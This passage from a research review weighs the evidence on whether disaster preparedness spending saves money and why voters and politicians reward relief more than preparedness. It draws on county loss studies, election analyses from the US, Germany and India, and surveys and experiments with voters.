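Petkov's estimates depend heavily on the comparison group. When Petkov matched counties on risk alone, the five-year saving was 60 cents per dollar spent, and it rose to $1.13 after matching on income and population too. Petkov thinks this is because richer counties protect themselves privately, which makes public spending look less useful. The sample excludes the counties with the worst 1% of losses, so the estimates may miss some of the savings from protection against extreme disasters.

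The results for different kinds of county are harder to believe. In high-risk counties, Petkov found no clear saving from heavy overall spending, but estimated that moderate federal spending saved $57 per dollar. The estimates probably vary this much because they are based on so few counties and storms. It is still plausible that returns differ widely between places. MIT's *Where flood policy helps most and where it could do more* describes a study of a FEMA community flood program whose effects varied with residents' income and education.

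Some individual projects have had low returns. Petkov cites Dundas's study of a 22-foot dune system in Harvey Cedars, New Jersey, that cost $261 million. In Hurricane Sandy, which Petkov describes as a 700-year event, the dunes saved $58 million compared with losses in a nearby town that had none, or 22 cents per dollar spent. The dunes will also protect the town in other storms, and home buyers seem to expect this, but house prices rose by only 65 cents per dollar spent.

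### Comparing houses in the same disaster

Studies of building standards avoid many of these problems because they can compare houses that faced the same fire or storm. *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower 2026) examines American homes exposed to wildfires since 2000. California required fire-resistant construction in some places and years but not in others, which made it possible to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of a house's age. In a wildfire, a California home built under the code after 2008 is 40% less likely to burn down than one from 1990, according to NBER's *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* (2022). The code also helps neighbors, because houses that don't catch fire can't spread it to the homes around them.

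The evidence on wind comes from insurance claims after Hurricane Sally, which hit Alabama in 2020. Homes that met the insurers' FORTIFIED standard had 55% to 74% fewer claims, and their average claim was 15% to 40% smaller, according to the Alabama Department of Insurance's *Fortified homes performed better during Hurricane Sally than traditional construction, study shows*. However, FORTIFIED is voluntary, and people who pay for a stronger roof may also look after their houses better. This is less of a concern in California, where builders had to follow the fire code.

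ASIS International's *Resilient Construction* puts the extra cost of meeting the FORTIFIED standard at 0.5% to 3% for a new house and 6% to 16% for an existing one. It reports an estimate that insurers would have paid 75% less, saving $112 million, if every house Hurricane Sally affected in two counties had met the standard. But 46% of claims involved falling trees or other debris, which the standard does not prevent. The 75% and 46% figures can both be right only if the debris claims were fairly small.

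These studies show how much a standard helps in a disaster, but they don't give a benefit-cost ratio, which also depends on how often disasters happen.

### When protection attracts building

In the early version of the hurricane study, Davlasheridze compared different kinds of spending across 864 counties between 1989 and 2009. Counties that effectively enforced their building codes lost an average of $2.02 million less. FEMA projects for planning, public awareness and warnings reduced losses most. But major structural and infrastructure projects, which include dams and levees, were associated with higher losses.

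Davlasheridze offers several explanations. A storm may exceed what a levee can hold, people may take fewer precautions because they feel safe or expect aid, or the levee may encourage people to build behind it. None of these is certain, because places with a lot of expensive infrastructure also have more to lose.

There is good evidence that levees attract building. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees increased the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas. The effect faded but lasted for decades. Levees are sometimes built for this purpose. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016), Pinter, a scientist at the University of California, Davis, argues that the levees around Natomas, a neighborhood of Sacramento, were meant to encourage billions of dollars of construction.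 Developers profited, while residents and taxpayers across the country carry the long-term risk. Pinter supports levees for places that are already dense and valuable, such as downtown Sacramento.

Suppose the town's flood wall holds back the 100-year flood, but a rarer flood, with a 0.2% chance each year, would pour over the top. With $15 million of damage at stake, the wall reduces the expected loss from $150,000 a year to $30,000. If new building triples the potential damage to $45 million, the expected loss rises to $90,000 a year, which cancels half of the wall's benefit. The wall still reduces expected damage, but the rare flood now does three times as much damage as it would have done if nobody had built the wall. Including that flood in a study could easily make walls appear to increase losses. Loss records also leave out the value of the new houses to the people who live in them.

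Governments can also reduce damage by not encouraging construction in risky areas. In 1982, Congress withdrew federal support for development, including flood insurance, from designated parts of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation* finds that this substantially reduced federal flood insurance claims and increased the property tax base of coastal counties. The policy is among the least expensive flood measures for the government, but a study of preparedness spending would not count it.

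### Where records and models agree

County loss records cover mainly physical damage, so they are best compared with the property savings in the engineering studies. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that each dollar of federal grants saves roughly $6, of which about $2.10 is property. Petkov's estimate of almost $3 over 20 years is fairly close to the property figure. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Spending for Flood Adaptations* (2024) gives a similar estimate for flood projects, an average of $2 to $3 of damage averted per dollar. Healy and Malhotra's estimate of $15 is well above all of these, though its range starts at about $3.

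Building codes also do well under both methods. The institute's ratio does not cover the Army Corps of Engineers' levees, which may explain why the two methods appear to give different results for large structures. The county studies cannot be used to check the institute's estimates of avoided deaths and injuries.

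## Election results after relief and preparedness spending

An official seeking reelection may want to know whether a flood wall wins votes, as well as how much damage it prevents. Researchers call the votes an incumbent gains from a policy, other things equal, its electoral reward. Healy and Malhotra estimated this reward for relief and preparedness spending in the same American presidential elections and found a reward only for relief.

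"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in almost every US county with the vote share of the president's party there. It covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and counts spending over the three years before each one. It uses presidential elections because the president has a lot of control over FEMA and the other agencies that hand out the money.

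As in their estimates of damage, Healy and Malhotra compare each county with its own average and allow for nationwide swings. Their regression includes a separate constant, called a fixed effect, for each county and each election year. If the president's party loses 4 points nationally but only 3 in a county that has just received far more relief than usual, the 1-point difference counts as an effect of relief. Healy and Malhotra also control for the same party's previous result in the county, because a Republican county favors the president's party only when the president is a Republican.

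Relief won votes. The estimated coefficient is 0.454, and it applies to the natural logarithm of relief per person plus $1. When relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party therefore gains:

0.454 × [ln(10 + 1) − ln(1 + 1)] ≈ 0.77 percentage points

Healy and Malhotra calculate that 1% more relief nationwide would cost $122 million over a four-year term and win about 4,500 votes out of 100 million, or one vote for every $27,000. That figure applies to a government that already spends heavily. Because their model uses the logarithm of relief spending, the first dollars win many more votes than later ones. If relief rose from $1 to $10 a person in every county, an extra vote would cost about $3,400 by the same method.

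Healy and Malhotra found no measurable electoral benefit from preparedness spending. Its coefficient is −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.07. When they dropped each election from the data in turn, the estimate ranged from −0.19 to 0.01 and was never statistically significant. They also firmly rejected the hypothesis that relief and preparedness spending have the same coefficient.

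The coefficients compare equal percentage increases, but 1% of the preparedness budget was about $8 million over a term, much less than 1% of the relief budget. To win votes at the same cost as relief, $27,000 each, preparedness would need a coefficient of only about 0.03, which is within the confidence interval. The data are therefore consistent with an extra dollar winning as many votes in either use, though the best estimate is slightly below zero and so doesn't support that idea. The data do show that presidents gained votes from relief, and not from preparedness, at the amounts they spent.

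### Healy and Malhotra's tests of why

About 45% of preparedness money went to projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, and this spending had no statistically significant effect on votes (coefficient −0.142, standard error 0.124). This suggests that misplaced credit doesn't fully explain why preparedness spending fails to win votes. Voters may credit the wrong president when a levee takes six years to build and opens under the other party, but that is unlikely for projects completed within one term.

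Voters might also forget earlier spending. If so, money spent in the last year before an election should win more votes than money spent before that, yet Healy and Malhotra got similar results whether they counted one year of spending or three. They conclude that shortsightedness probably doesn't explain the pattern. This seems too strong, because the test only addresses whether voters remember. A voter who remembers every project but cares little about damage ten years from now would ignore preparedness spending in all three years. Healy and Malhotra do call voters "myopic", but they mean that voters seem unwilling to pay for protection before a disaster.

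Healy and Malhotra found no level of preparedness spending above which voters begin to respond, as there might be if people noticed only large projects. However, they had no measure of news coverage and little large spending to observe. Excluding the firefighting grants that followed the September 11 attacks, preparedness spending averaged less than $2 a person in the three years before each election.

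Their most informative test separates money that goes to individuals from money that pays for shared benefits. A payment to a farmer for lost crops belongs to the first group, and a grant to a town for clearing debris belongs to the second. Only the payments to individuals won votes:

| Type of spending | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | 0.522 | 0.129 |
| Relief for shared benefits | −0.051 | 0.160 |
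| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.130 | 0.514 |
| Preparedness for shared benefits | −0.101 | 0.087 |

Relief spending on shared benefits won no more votes than preparedness spending. Voters may therefore be rewarding direct payments over public services, rather than relief over preparedness. Testing this requires knowing how voters respond to preparedness money that goes directly to households, but only 0.4% of preparedness money did. The confidence interval for the effect of that spending runs from about −1.1 to 0.9, which includes a reward larger than the one for relief.

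Results from Project Impact, a small FEMA program in the late 1990s, suggest that voters can respond to preparedness. FEMA gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and worked directly with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favorable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this result as only suggestive because FEMA chose the communities, which may have differed from other places in ways that also affected their votes.

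### How much relief can win

The largest estimate of the votes gained from disaster relief comes from Germany. In August 2002, about a month before a federal election, the Elbe river rose to its highest recorded level. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats (SPD) were behind in the polls. The government sent 45,000 soldiers, began paying €500 to each affected person within days, and set up a relief fund of €7.1 billion. It won the election with four seats more than it needed for a majority.

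In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) compared 29 electoral districts affected by the 2002 Elbe flood with the rest of Germany. Between the 1998 and 2002 elections, the governing SPD's vote share fell by about 3 points in unaffected districts but rose by about 4 in affected ones, which suggests that the flood response raised it by about 7 points there. The party's vote share had changed almost identically in both groups between 1994 and 1998, and monthly polls show similar trends in both until the flood.

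The flood seems to explain the SPD's gains better than Schröder's opposition to a war in Iraq, the most obvious alternative. Nearly all the flooded districts were in eastern Germany, so another issue that mattered more in the east could have produced the same result. But in August about 15% of eastern voters named the flood among the country's three most important problems, and only about 1% named Iraq. The SPD's gains also shrank with distance from the river within eastern states, which would be hard to explain if foreign policy had caused them.

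About a quarter of the gain, or 2 points, remained at the next election in 2005. By 2009 the estimate had fallen to between 0.7 and 1.3 points, depending on the controls, and was no longer clearly different from zero. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard these figures as an upper limit on how long gratitude lasts, because the aid was unusually large and arrived just before a vote. They estimate that each vote gained cost a little over €60,000 in 2002, or €48,600 when they include the gain in 2005. Both estimates assume that the money alone won the votes, although the soldiers and the ministers' visits may have helped.

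If voters' gratitude for relief can last into a second election, relief spending helps politicians even more than Healy and Malhotra's figures suggest, and preparedness spending is even less attractive to them by comparison.

American voters also seem to respond to the decision to help, separately from any money they receive. A governor normally has to ask the president for a disaster declaration before the federal government responds, and only the president can grant or refuse it. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied declarations and refusals in the six months before elections from 1970 to 2006. A declaration raised the governor's vote share in the county by about 4 points and the president's by about half a point. A refusal lowered the president's share across the state by almost a point and raised the governor's by 2.7 points, although nobody received anything, so some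 voters apparently gave governors credit just for asking.

Damage itself lost votes for both presidents and governors. For governors, $1,950 of damage per 10,000 residents, or about 20 cents each, was enough to lose a percentage point of the vote, though this probably reflects the regression's logarithmic scale more than voters' anger. No county in the data suffered enough damage to cancel what a governor gained from a declaration. Taken literally, this means that a governor wins more votes after a disaster and a declaration than after no disaster, so a flood wall that prevented both would lose the governor votes. That may read too much into the estimates, since governors who obtain declarations could also be more capable. Gasper and Reeves say only that the chance to offset the damage may tempt politicians to spend too little on mitigation.

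Healy and Malhotra, by contrast, found that governors gain nothing from federal relief. The findings may differ because Healy and Malhotra counted relief dollars over three years, while Gasper and Reeves counted disaster declarations shortly before a vote and included only governors who were running again.

Indian voters gave much less credit for relief. Cole, Healy and Werker (2012), in *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?*, used monsoon rainfall to study more than 21,000 state election contests between 1977 and 1999. They estimated the best amount of rain for crops in each district and measured how much each year's monsoon differed from it. A difference of one standard deviation reduced the value of the harvest by about 5% and the ruling coalition's vote share by 3.25 percentage points. State governments spent more on relief after bad rains, and an average increase won back about half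 a point, or one seventh of the vote share they had lost because of the weather. Even governments that spent far more than average lost votes overall.

Governments that give generous relief may also govern better in other ways, and voters could be rewarding that. Cole and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the result, because relief won votes only when it was given in the year before an election. Voters ignored both relief and rainfall from the year before that. If they were judging general competence, they should have rewarded the earlier relief too.

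The evidence on memory is therefore mixed. Indian voters responded only to the last year, German voters still remembered the flood after three years, and American voters weighed three years of spending about as heavily as one. These are the estimates for relief:

| Politician | What happened | Change in vote share, in points |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. president's party | Relief rose from $1 to $10 a person | +0.8 |
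| U.S. president's party | President granted a disaster declaration | +0.5 |
| U.S. president's party | President refused a declaration | −0.9 |
| U.S. governor | President granted a declaration | +4.0 |
| U.S. governor | President refused a declaration | +2.7 |
| German Social Democrats | Government response to the Elbe flood | +7 in 2002, +2 in 2005 |
| Indian state ruling coalition | Average increase in relief after poor rains | +0.5 |

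Relief spending doesn't always prevent the incumbent party from losing. The federal government paid more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the mishandled first days, which dominated the news, better than the generous payments that followed. The Iraq war and the financial crisis must have mattered too, so Katrina is weak evidence for or against the idea that relief wins votes.

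### Where politicians send relief

Politicians behave as if they expect relief to win votes. Healy and Malhotra found that, after adjusting for damage, a county received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the last election. They found no such pattern in preparedness spending.

Chen's study of Florida after the 2004 hurricanes, which Healy and Malhotra cite, suggests that relief spending can win votes even in places that are already loyal. Relief won President Bush one vote for about every $7,000 spent in Republican precincts and none in Democratic ones.

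In *Governors as Opportunists*, Gasper and Reeves (2010) cite evidence that presidents are more likely to give disaster aid to battleground states. Governors may know this, and Gasper and Reeves argue that governors use their state's electoral importance when they request disaster declarations.

The bias may begin before a request reaches the president. After a disaster, FEMA staff help assess the damage and list the counties that may need federal aid. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, compared these lists for 133 floods since 2008 with a model of how high the rivers had risen. Using the model avoids relying on local officials' damage reports, which could carry the same bias. In an average flood, a county where the president's vote margin was about 39 points lower was 4 percentage points less likely to be listed. This gap is substantial, since only 22% of the counties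 in the data were listed.

The bias disappeared in the worst floods and was much smaller when a career civil servant ran the process. Farkas and Kim argue that staff anticipate what the president wants. They also report a 37-point gap in whether counties finally received aid, but this figure leaves out the part of their estimate that varies with flood size. With that part included, the gap in an average flood is again roughly 4 points.

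The evidence of political steering of relief is weaker in India. State governments seemed to increase relief more after bad rains when an election was near, but the difference Cole and colleagues found was not statistically significant.

This evidence shows that electoral calculation can influence a decision that officials are supposed to base on need. That makes it more believable that politicians neglect preparedness to win votes, though it doesn't prove that they do.

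### When preparedness wins votes

Studies outside American presidential elections disagree about whether voters reward preparedness. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who ran for re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster reduced a mayor's chance of winning. Prevention plans softened the effect of disasters on town budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for having these plans. They did reward mayors who spent on investment or reduced the town's debt.

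Morvan and Paty read this as evidence that voters are myopic, but their findings leave room for doubt. A prevention plan is much harder to notice than a new building. If the plan protects the town's budget, it may help the mayor reduce debt, which voters do reward. The mayor would then gain votes from the plan even if nobody in the town had heard of it.

A program in Mexico City that helped poorer households cope with water shortages had the opposite result. The city introduced it between two presidential elections. In *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025) found that support for the governing party was higher in neighborhoods that received the program than in similar ones that did not, in the votes for both president and governor.

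Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez stress that the program aimed at future resilience rather than immediate benefits. But they also suggest that it won votes because households came to rely less on inadequate water sources, which a family would notice well before the next severe drought. A flood wall offers no comparable benefit in a dry year. The program also reached people in their own homes, which almost none of the American preparedness money did. The result is therefore compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, since they had too little data to test preparedness spending of this kind.

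A private benefit to households doesn't always win votes. California has temporarily barred insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. This protection is easy to understand and households receive it before a disaster, although it isn't strictly preparedness because it doesn't stop houses from burning down. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports that the policy had no overall effect on support for incumbents.

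The same study found a modest electoral reward in places where insurers had previously dropped few customers, and none where the problem was chronic. The researchers suggest that voters consider whether a measure is big enough for the problem. A temporary ban may reassure someone who has just begun to worry about insurance, but not someone who has struggled to keep a policy for years. In surveys, residents of the worst-affected areas already held more negative and more settled opinions of the governor, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers developed it after finding no overall effect, so it needs testing on another policy.

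These studies suggest that voters are more likely to reward preparedness when it improves their own lives before the next election. If so, flood walls and building codes are less likely to win votes, because their benefits are mostly shared and mostly invisible until a disaster. The evidence comes from only a few cases, however, and voters in Mexico City may have been rewarding better water rather than preparedness.

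### What a missing reward can mean

A near-zero coefficient on preparedness spending can have several explanations. Suppose a president pays for a flood wall and gains no votes in the county. Residents may think the wall was a waste of money, may never have heard of it, or may doubt that it will hold. They may like it but credit the mayor. Some may be grateful while others resent losing their view of the river, so the gains and losses cancel out. Election returns would look the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Publicity could help if voters haven't noticed the wall, but not if they think it was a waste.

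Voters sometimes support preparedness when they can vote on it directly. In 2006, a year after Katrina, 64% of Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, most of it for levees in the Central Valley. In Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect, 67% voted in favor. Voters have no such opportunity in a presidential election, because levees are one small issue among many. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2026) argues from surveys that most Americans firmly support prevention.

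Healy and Malhotra accept that a disaster can make voters care about levees, but think the effect soon fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The 2008 question allowed only one answer, so the true fall was probably smaller. Some of the fall may reflect repairs the government had made by then.

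It is also harder to isolate the effect of preparedness spending on votes than the effect of relief. The Elbe flood makes a good test of relief because its timing was accidental, whereas governments choose when and where to spend on preparedness. If presidents spend more on it in counties where they are already losing support, voters could reward the spending and the estimated effect could still be zero. Fixed effects don't solve this, because they remove only county differences that stay constant over time and changes shared by the whole country.

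Politicians may be partly responsible for the lack of electoral reward for preparedness spending. An incumbent who expects no credit for a flood wall has little reason to campaign on it, so voters may never hear about it and can't reward the incumbent for it. Past elections can't show how those voters would respond to a candidate who campaigned heavily on the wall.

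## Surveys and experiments with voters and officials

Election results can't show what voters were thinking, so several researchers have asked them directly. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults online in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should prioritize preparedness, which the researchers call "prevention", and 20% said it should prioritize relief.

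People can say they prefer preparedness without wanting to pay for it. Gilens and colleagues therefore also asked about each kind of spending separately, reminding respondents that spending much more might require higher taxes. About 29% wanted much more spending on preparedness and 22% wanted much more on relief. On a scale from 0 (much less) to 1 (much more), preparedness averaged 0.72 and relief 0.68. Most people apparently want more of both, and the wide gap appears only when they have to choose between the two. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose preparedness over relief.

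Before explaining the difference between preparedness and relief, the researchers asked respondents to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. Preparedness came up in 30% of the answers and relief in 33%. Respondents who mentioned preparedness were 11 percentage points more likely to later prioritize it, which suggests that they already held that opinion. However, the researchers counted vaccines and climate policy as preparedness, and many Americans were thinking about vaccines in 2021.

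The pandemic also affects the headline figure of 69%, because the 2021 questions covered both "natural and public health disasters". In 2023, the researchers asked a random third of respondents about natural disasters alone. In that group, 59% put preparedness first, 61% wanted more spending on it, and 61% wanted more spending on relief. For floods and storms, 59% is probably a better guide than 69%.

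Both samples came from a commercial survey panel rather than a random draw of the population. The researchers weighted the answers to match the country by age, education, income and party, but people who join survey panels may still think differently about public spending in ways that weighting can't correct. Any such bias would have to be very large to reverse a lead of 69% to 20%.

Two later questions give a better reason for caution. After reading nine arguments for preparedness, respondents said whether they agreed with putting it ahead of relief. After reading ten arguments for relief, they said whether they agreed with the opposite. The average scores were 0.76 and 0.58, on a scale where 1 means strong agreement. A consistent person's two scores would add up to 1, but these averages add up to 1.34, so a good number of people must have agreed with both statements. This habit of agreeing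 raises both scores, so it doesn't explain why preparedness is ahead, but it does suggest that many of these opinions are not very firm.

Gilens and colleagues see support for preparedness as firmer than this. Among people who had read only the arguments for preparedness, support for putting it first averaged 0.80, compared with 0.72 among people who had already read the case for relief. Respondents also rated the arguments for preparedness as more persuasive, but that result depends on which arguments the researchers chose. One argument for preparedness was the estimate that $1 saves $15, while one for relief was that severe disasters are not very likely to happen again soon, which few people believed.

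*Prevention or relief?* (2026), a smaller experiment by other researchers, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Americans read about a fictional town facing a flood and rated either a relief policy or a preparedness policy. They did not support relief more than preparedness. When the townspeople were described as uncooperative with government policies, participants were less willing to pay for relief but supported preparedness just as much, perhaps because some people think victims have to deserve relief.

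### A governor who raises spending

To see whether these opinions might affect votes, Gilens and colleagues described a governor running for re-election in the respondent's own state. Each respondent considered four versions of the governor's record. If the governor had raised spending, the description added that they "increased taxes and cut other government programs" to pay for it. These are the average answers, where 0 means "definitely would not vote" for the governor and 1 means "definitely would":

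| What the governor did | Average likelihood of a vote |
|---|---|
| Raised preparedness spending | 0.57 |
| Did not raise preparedness spending | 0.44 |
| Raised relief spending | 0.48 |
| Did not raise relief spending | 0.45 |

In the study's regression, raising preparedness spending increased support for the governor by 0.129, 3.3 times the 0.039 increase from raising relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with preparedness spending and by 1.5 points with relief spending.

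The ratio is uncertain because the gain from relief is so small. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 0.02 to 0.06, which alone would allow a ratio anywhere between 2 and almost 7. But preparedness clearly won more support than relief in this experiment.

It is much less clear that real voters would respond this strongly. The researchers asked some respondents to imagine that they had voted for the governor last time, and others that they had not. Imagining a past vote raised the governor's score by only 0.041, less than a third of the effect of preparedness spending, even though in real elections past votes are among the best predictors of future ones. People who know only one or two facts about an imaginary governor will give those facts a lot of weight. Respondents had also just read the arguments for both kinds of spending, including the claim that $1 saves $15.

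The experiment may also underestimate how many votes relief wins. The hypothetical governor paid for relief with state taxes and cuts, whereas federal taxpayers elsewhere fund much of the relief that reaches an American county. Most respondents also had no reason to expect any of this relief themselves. In Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* (2026), 22% of registered voters said that a disaster or extreme weather had affected their household in the past year. Relief could easily matter little to the other 78% and still win many votes among those who receive it.

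*Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, says that Americans act on these opinions by voting for candidates who prioritize preparedness. This overstates the finding, because the candidates were imaginary. In the same announcement, Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project has support from both parties, and officials explain why it is needed. These conditions are hard to meet, and the experiment didn't test them.

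### What voters do in referendums

Referendums are better evidence because real voters decide whether to spend real money. Gilens and colleagues searched a national database for statewide measures devoted to preparing for natural disasters and found 12 between 1990 and 2022. State legislatures had put 11 of these on general-election ballots, and voters passed nine of the 11, or 82%. By comparison, voters passed 75% of the 1,895 statewide measures on all subjects that legislatures put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2016.

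With only 11 measures, the difference between 82% and 75% means very little. One more defeat would have lowered the 82% rate to 73%, and the twelfth measure, which the comparison leaves out, also failed. Preparedness does about as well as other measures that legislatures put to voters. In Texas, 78% of voters approved spending about $800 million on flood protection, and in New Jersey, 59% approved $400 million in bonds for dams and flood control. But Louisiana voters rejected a drought fund in 2002.

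Not every measure on the list is clearly preparedness. In 2020, Louisiana voters allowed the state to use its reserve fund for costs from federally declared disasters, which sounds more like relief. Legislatures can also hold a measure until a favorable moment, such as the months after a flood. Gilens and colleagues reply that legislatures time other referendums strategically too. When they compared preparedness measures only with tax and spending measures on the same state's ballot in the same year, 71% of the preparedness measures passed, compared with 65% of the others, but the comparison included only seven preparedness measures.

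They also looked for polls taken before these votes, to check whether people vote the way they answer surveys. They found only one, for California's 2006 flood bonds. About 60% of likely voters with an opinion said they would vote yes, and 64% of voters did.

Voters in a referendum decide on a single measure with a stated cost. But they can vote for every flood bond on the ballot without ever choosing a governor because of one.

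### Why living through a disaster changes so little

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, tested whether people who have been through a flood want more protection against the next one. They asked each of 2,618 Americans to divide a $100 million budget between disaster preparedness and relief.

In Bechtel and Mannino's study, the median respondent gave preparedness about $48 million out of $100 million, with the rest going to relief. They calculate that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, a ratio that would give preparedness only about $3 million. They emphasize that $48 million is significantly less than half and present their study as an explanation of public opposition, while Gilens and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence of mass support. Gilens and colleagues' reading seems more reasonable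 when compared with actual budgets. But people with no firm opinion also tend to split money roughly evenly, so the answer doesn't show much enthusiasm.

Experience of disasters made almost no difference. People who reported suffering most from disasters in the past ten years gave only $0.6 million more to preparedness than those who reported suffering least, with a margin of error of about $2 million. Official records of damage and injuries in each person's county didn't predict the answers either. Patience made a small difference, with the most patient third giving about $2 million more than the least patient third.

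Bechtel and Mannino suggest that people who experience a flood learn that floods happen, but not that protection would have cost less than the aid. Gilens and colleagues report results that fit this explanation. People who had suffered serious damage from a natural disaster, or were close to someone who had, wanted somewhat more spending on both preparedness and relief, but were no more likely than others to put preparedness first.

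If people lack information about costs, giving it to them should change their answers. Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of their respondents that, according to experts, more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount allocated to preparedness from about $44 million to $50 million, with similar effects among supporters of both parties. Telling people what relief can do had no effect, perhaps because they already knew.

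The $5 million increase is small, given that people had just read that preparedness could have prevented 93% of Katrina's damage. They still gave half of the money to relief. That may be reasonable, since some disasters will happen anyway and the question didn't say how much relief they would require. But the result makes it doubtful that voters would demand a very different budget if they knew the benefit-cost ratios. The effect also may not last, since the researchers measured it within the same survey.

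Respondents also considered a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million on a river that floods about once in ten years. The dam cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million, depending on the version of the question. If it lasted 50 years, its benefit-cost ratio at a 3% discount rate would be about 26 at the lowest price and 3.7 at the highest. Support depended on the price, as one would expect, but even at $2 million more than 30% of people were opposed or indifferent. The question mentioned that some people thought the dam wasn't worth building because floods were so rare, an argument a determined opponent would also make in a real campaign.

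Telling people how much disaster aid the government pays can also increase their support for preparing in advance. *Disaster Aid and Support for Mandatory Insurance* (Garbarino, Möhrle and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,000 households in Germany, where few people have flood insurance and the government pays generous aid after large floods. Most households expected much less aid than the government usually gives. Learning the true amount made them more supportive of compulsory flood insurance, possibly because they hadn't realized how much they were already paying through their taxes for other people's flood damage.

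### Doubts about whether preparedness works

Voters may like the idea of preparedness but doubt that their own politicians will do it well. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) examined this in southern Malawi, where seasonal rains cause floods nearly every year. A flood there in 2015 killed 106 people and displaced 230,000.

Interviewers asked 810 people in 36 villages to make six choices, each between two imaginary candidates for parliament who had both dealt with a recent flood. The candidates differed at random in seven ways. One might have worked hard on a disaster preparedness plan, for example, while the other had attended meetings to coordinate relief. The interviewers also said whether each candidate's plan had limited the damage, and whether the candidate had donated money to the village or been convicted of corruption. Because the differences were random,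 Hartmann could estimate how much each one changed a candidate's chance of winning.

Voters rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness. But a preparedness plan that had limited the damage won about as much support as a donation to the village. Hartmann concludes that people value preparedness that works, but expect it to fail more often than relief. If that expectation leads voters to give little credit for preparedness, politicians will do little of it, and voters will rarely see it succeed.

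The experiment supports this conclusion only indirectly, because Hartmann did not ask people whether they expected preparedness to work. Each description already stated whether the plan had limited the damage, so voters did not need to guess. They may have been thinking about how useful the candidate's efforts would be in the next flood, or they may simply like politicians who turn up after a disaster. Visiting the site won more support than anything else a candidate did, even though a visit does not repair any damage. The work before and after the flood also involved different tasks, and writing a plan may seem less impressive than going to meetings while people need food.

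Respondents who happened to see more candidates whose hard work on a plan had succeeded gave more credit for that work, and those who saw more failures gave less. Hartmann calls this evidence of learning only suggestive.

Distrust may also lead people to doubt preparedness, since money for a future flood is easier to waste or steal than aid that victims are waiting for. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), in *Who Do You Trust?*, studied distrust with a laboratory game in which players could lose real money. One player, the leader, knew the cost of preventing a disaster and could exaggerate it when telling the others, who then decided whether to pay their share.

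UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that players trusted the leader less and contributed less to prevention in versions of the game where the leader kept a benefit if the others paid too much. The article mentions thirty students playing in groups of five, so the result needs confirming in a larger, more varied sample. It does show that citizens can refuse to pay for preparedness even when they fully understand the danger, and with good reason. Andrews gives the example of a mayor in a small Oklahoma town who obtained disaster prevention money without a detailed plan and embezzled $4 million. Andrews suggests committing the money to specific projects in advance.

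Players behaved well when they had no such reason for suspicion. In *Is a Rational Politics of Disaster Possible?* (2021), the same researchers let people pay to protect others from a simulated disaster. According to Poliscidata's summary, players paid to help, recognized which kind of help was most useful, and even paid to find out. *Climate Games* (2024) is a book about the experiments by Andrews and colleagues, and its publisher sums up its message as "People will prevent disaster." It describes a harder version in which six players first take money from a common pool. The more they take, the more likely a disaster becomes and the more it costs to prevent.

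These games show what people are capable of, not what they do as voters. A player makes one decision at a time and knows exactly what is at stake. Unlike a voter, the player also sees the result within minutes.

Surveys give less support to the idea that distrust is the main obstacle. Gilens and colleagues presented the argument that preparedness money is easier for officials to misspend, and respondents rated it a middling reason to prefer relief. Bechtel and Mannino found no clear connection between trust in politicians and the amount people gave to preparedness. In Malawi, a corruption conviction reduced support for candidates more than anything else did, but it didn't change how much credit they got for working on a plan. Perhaps people worry about corruption only when a particular leader stands to gain from a particular project, as the leader did in the game. Distrust could then block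 individual projects without making people oppose preparedness in general, a possibility that formal models of elections examine.

### What legislators believe about voters

Politicians may underestimate how much voters want preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) surveyed state legislators and the public, and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, while legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief.

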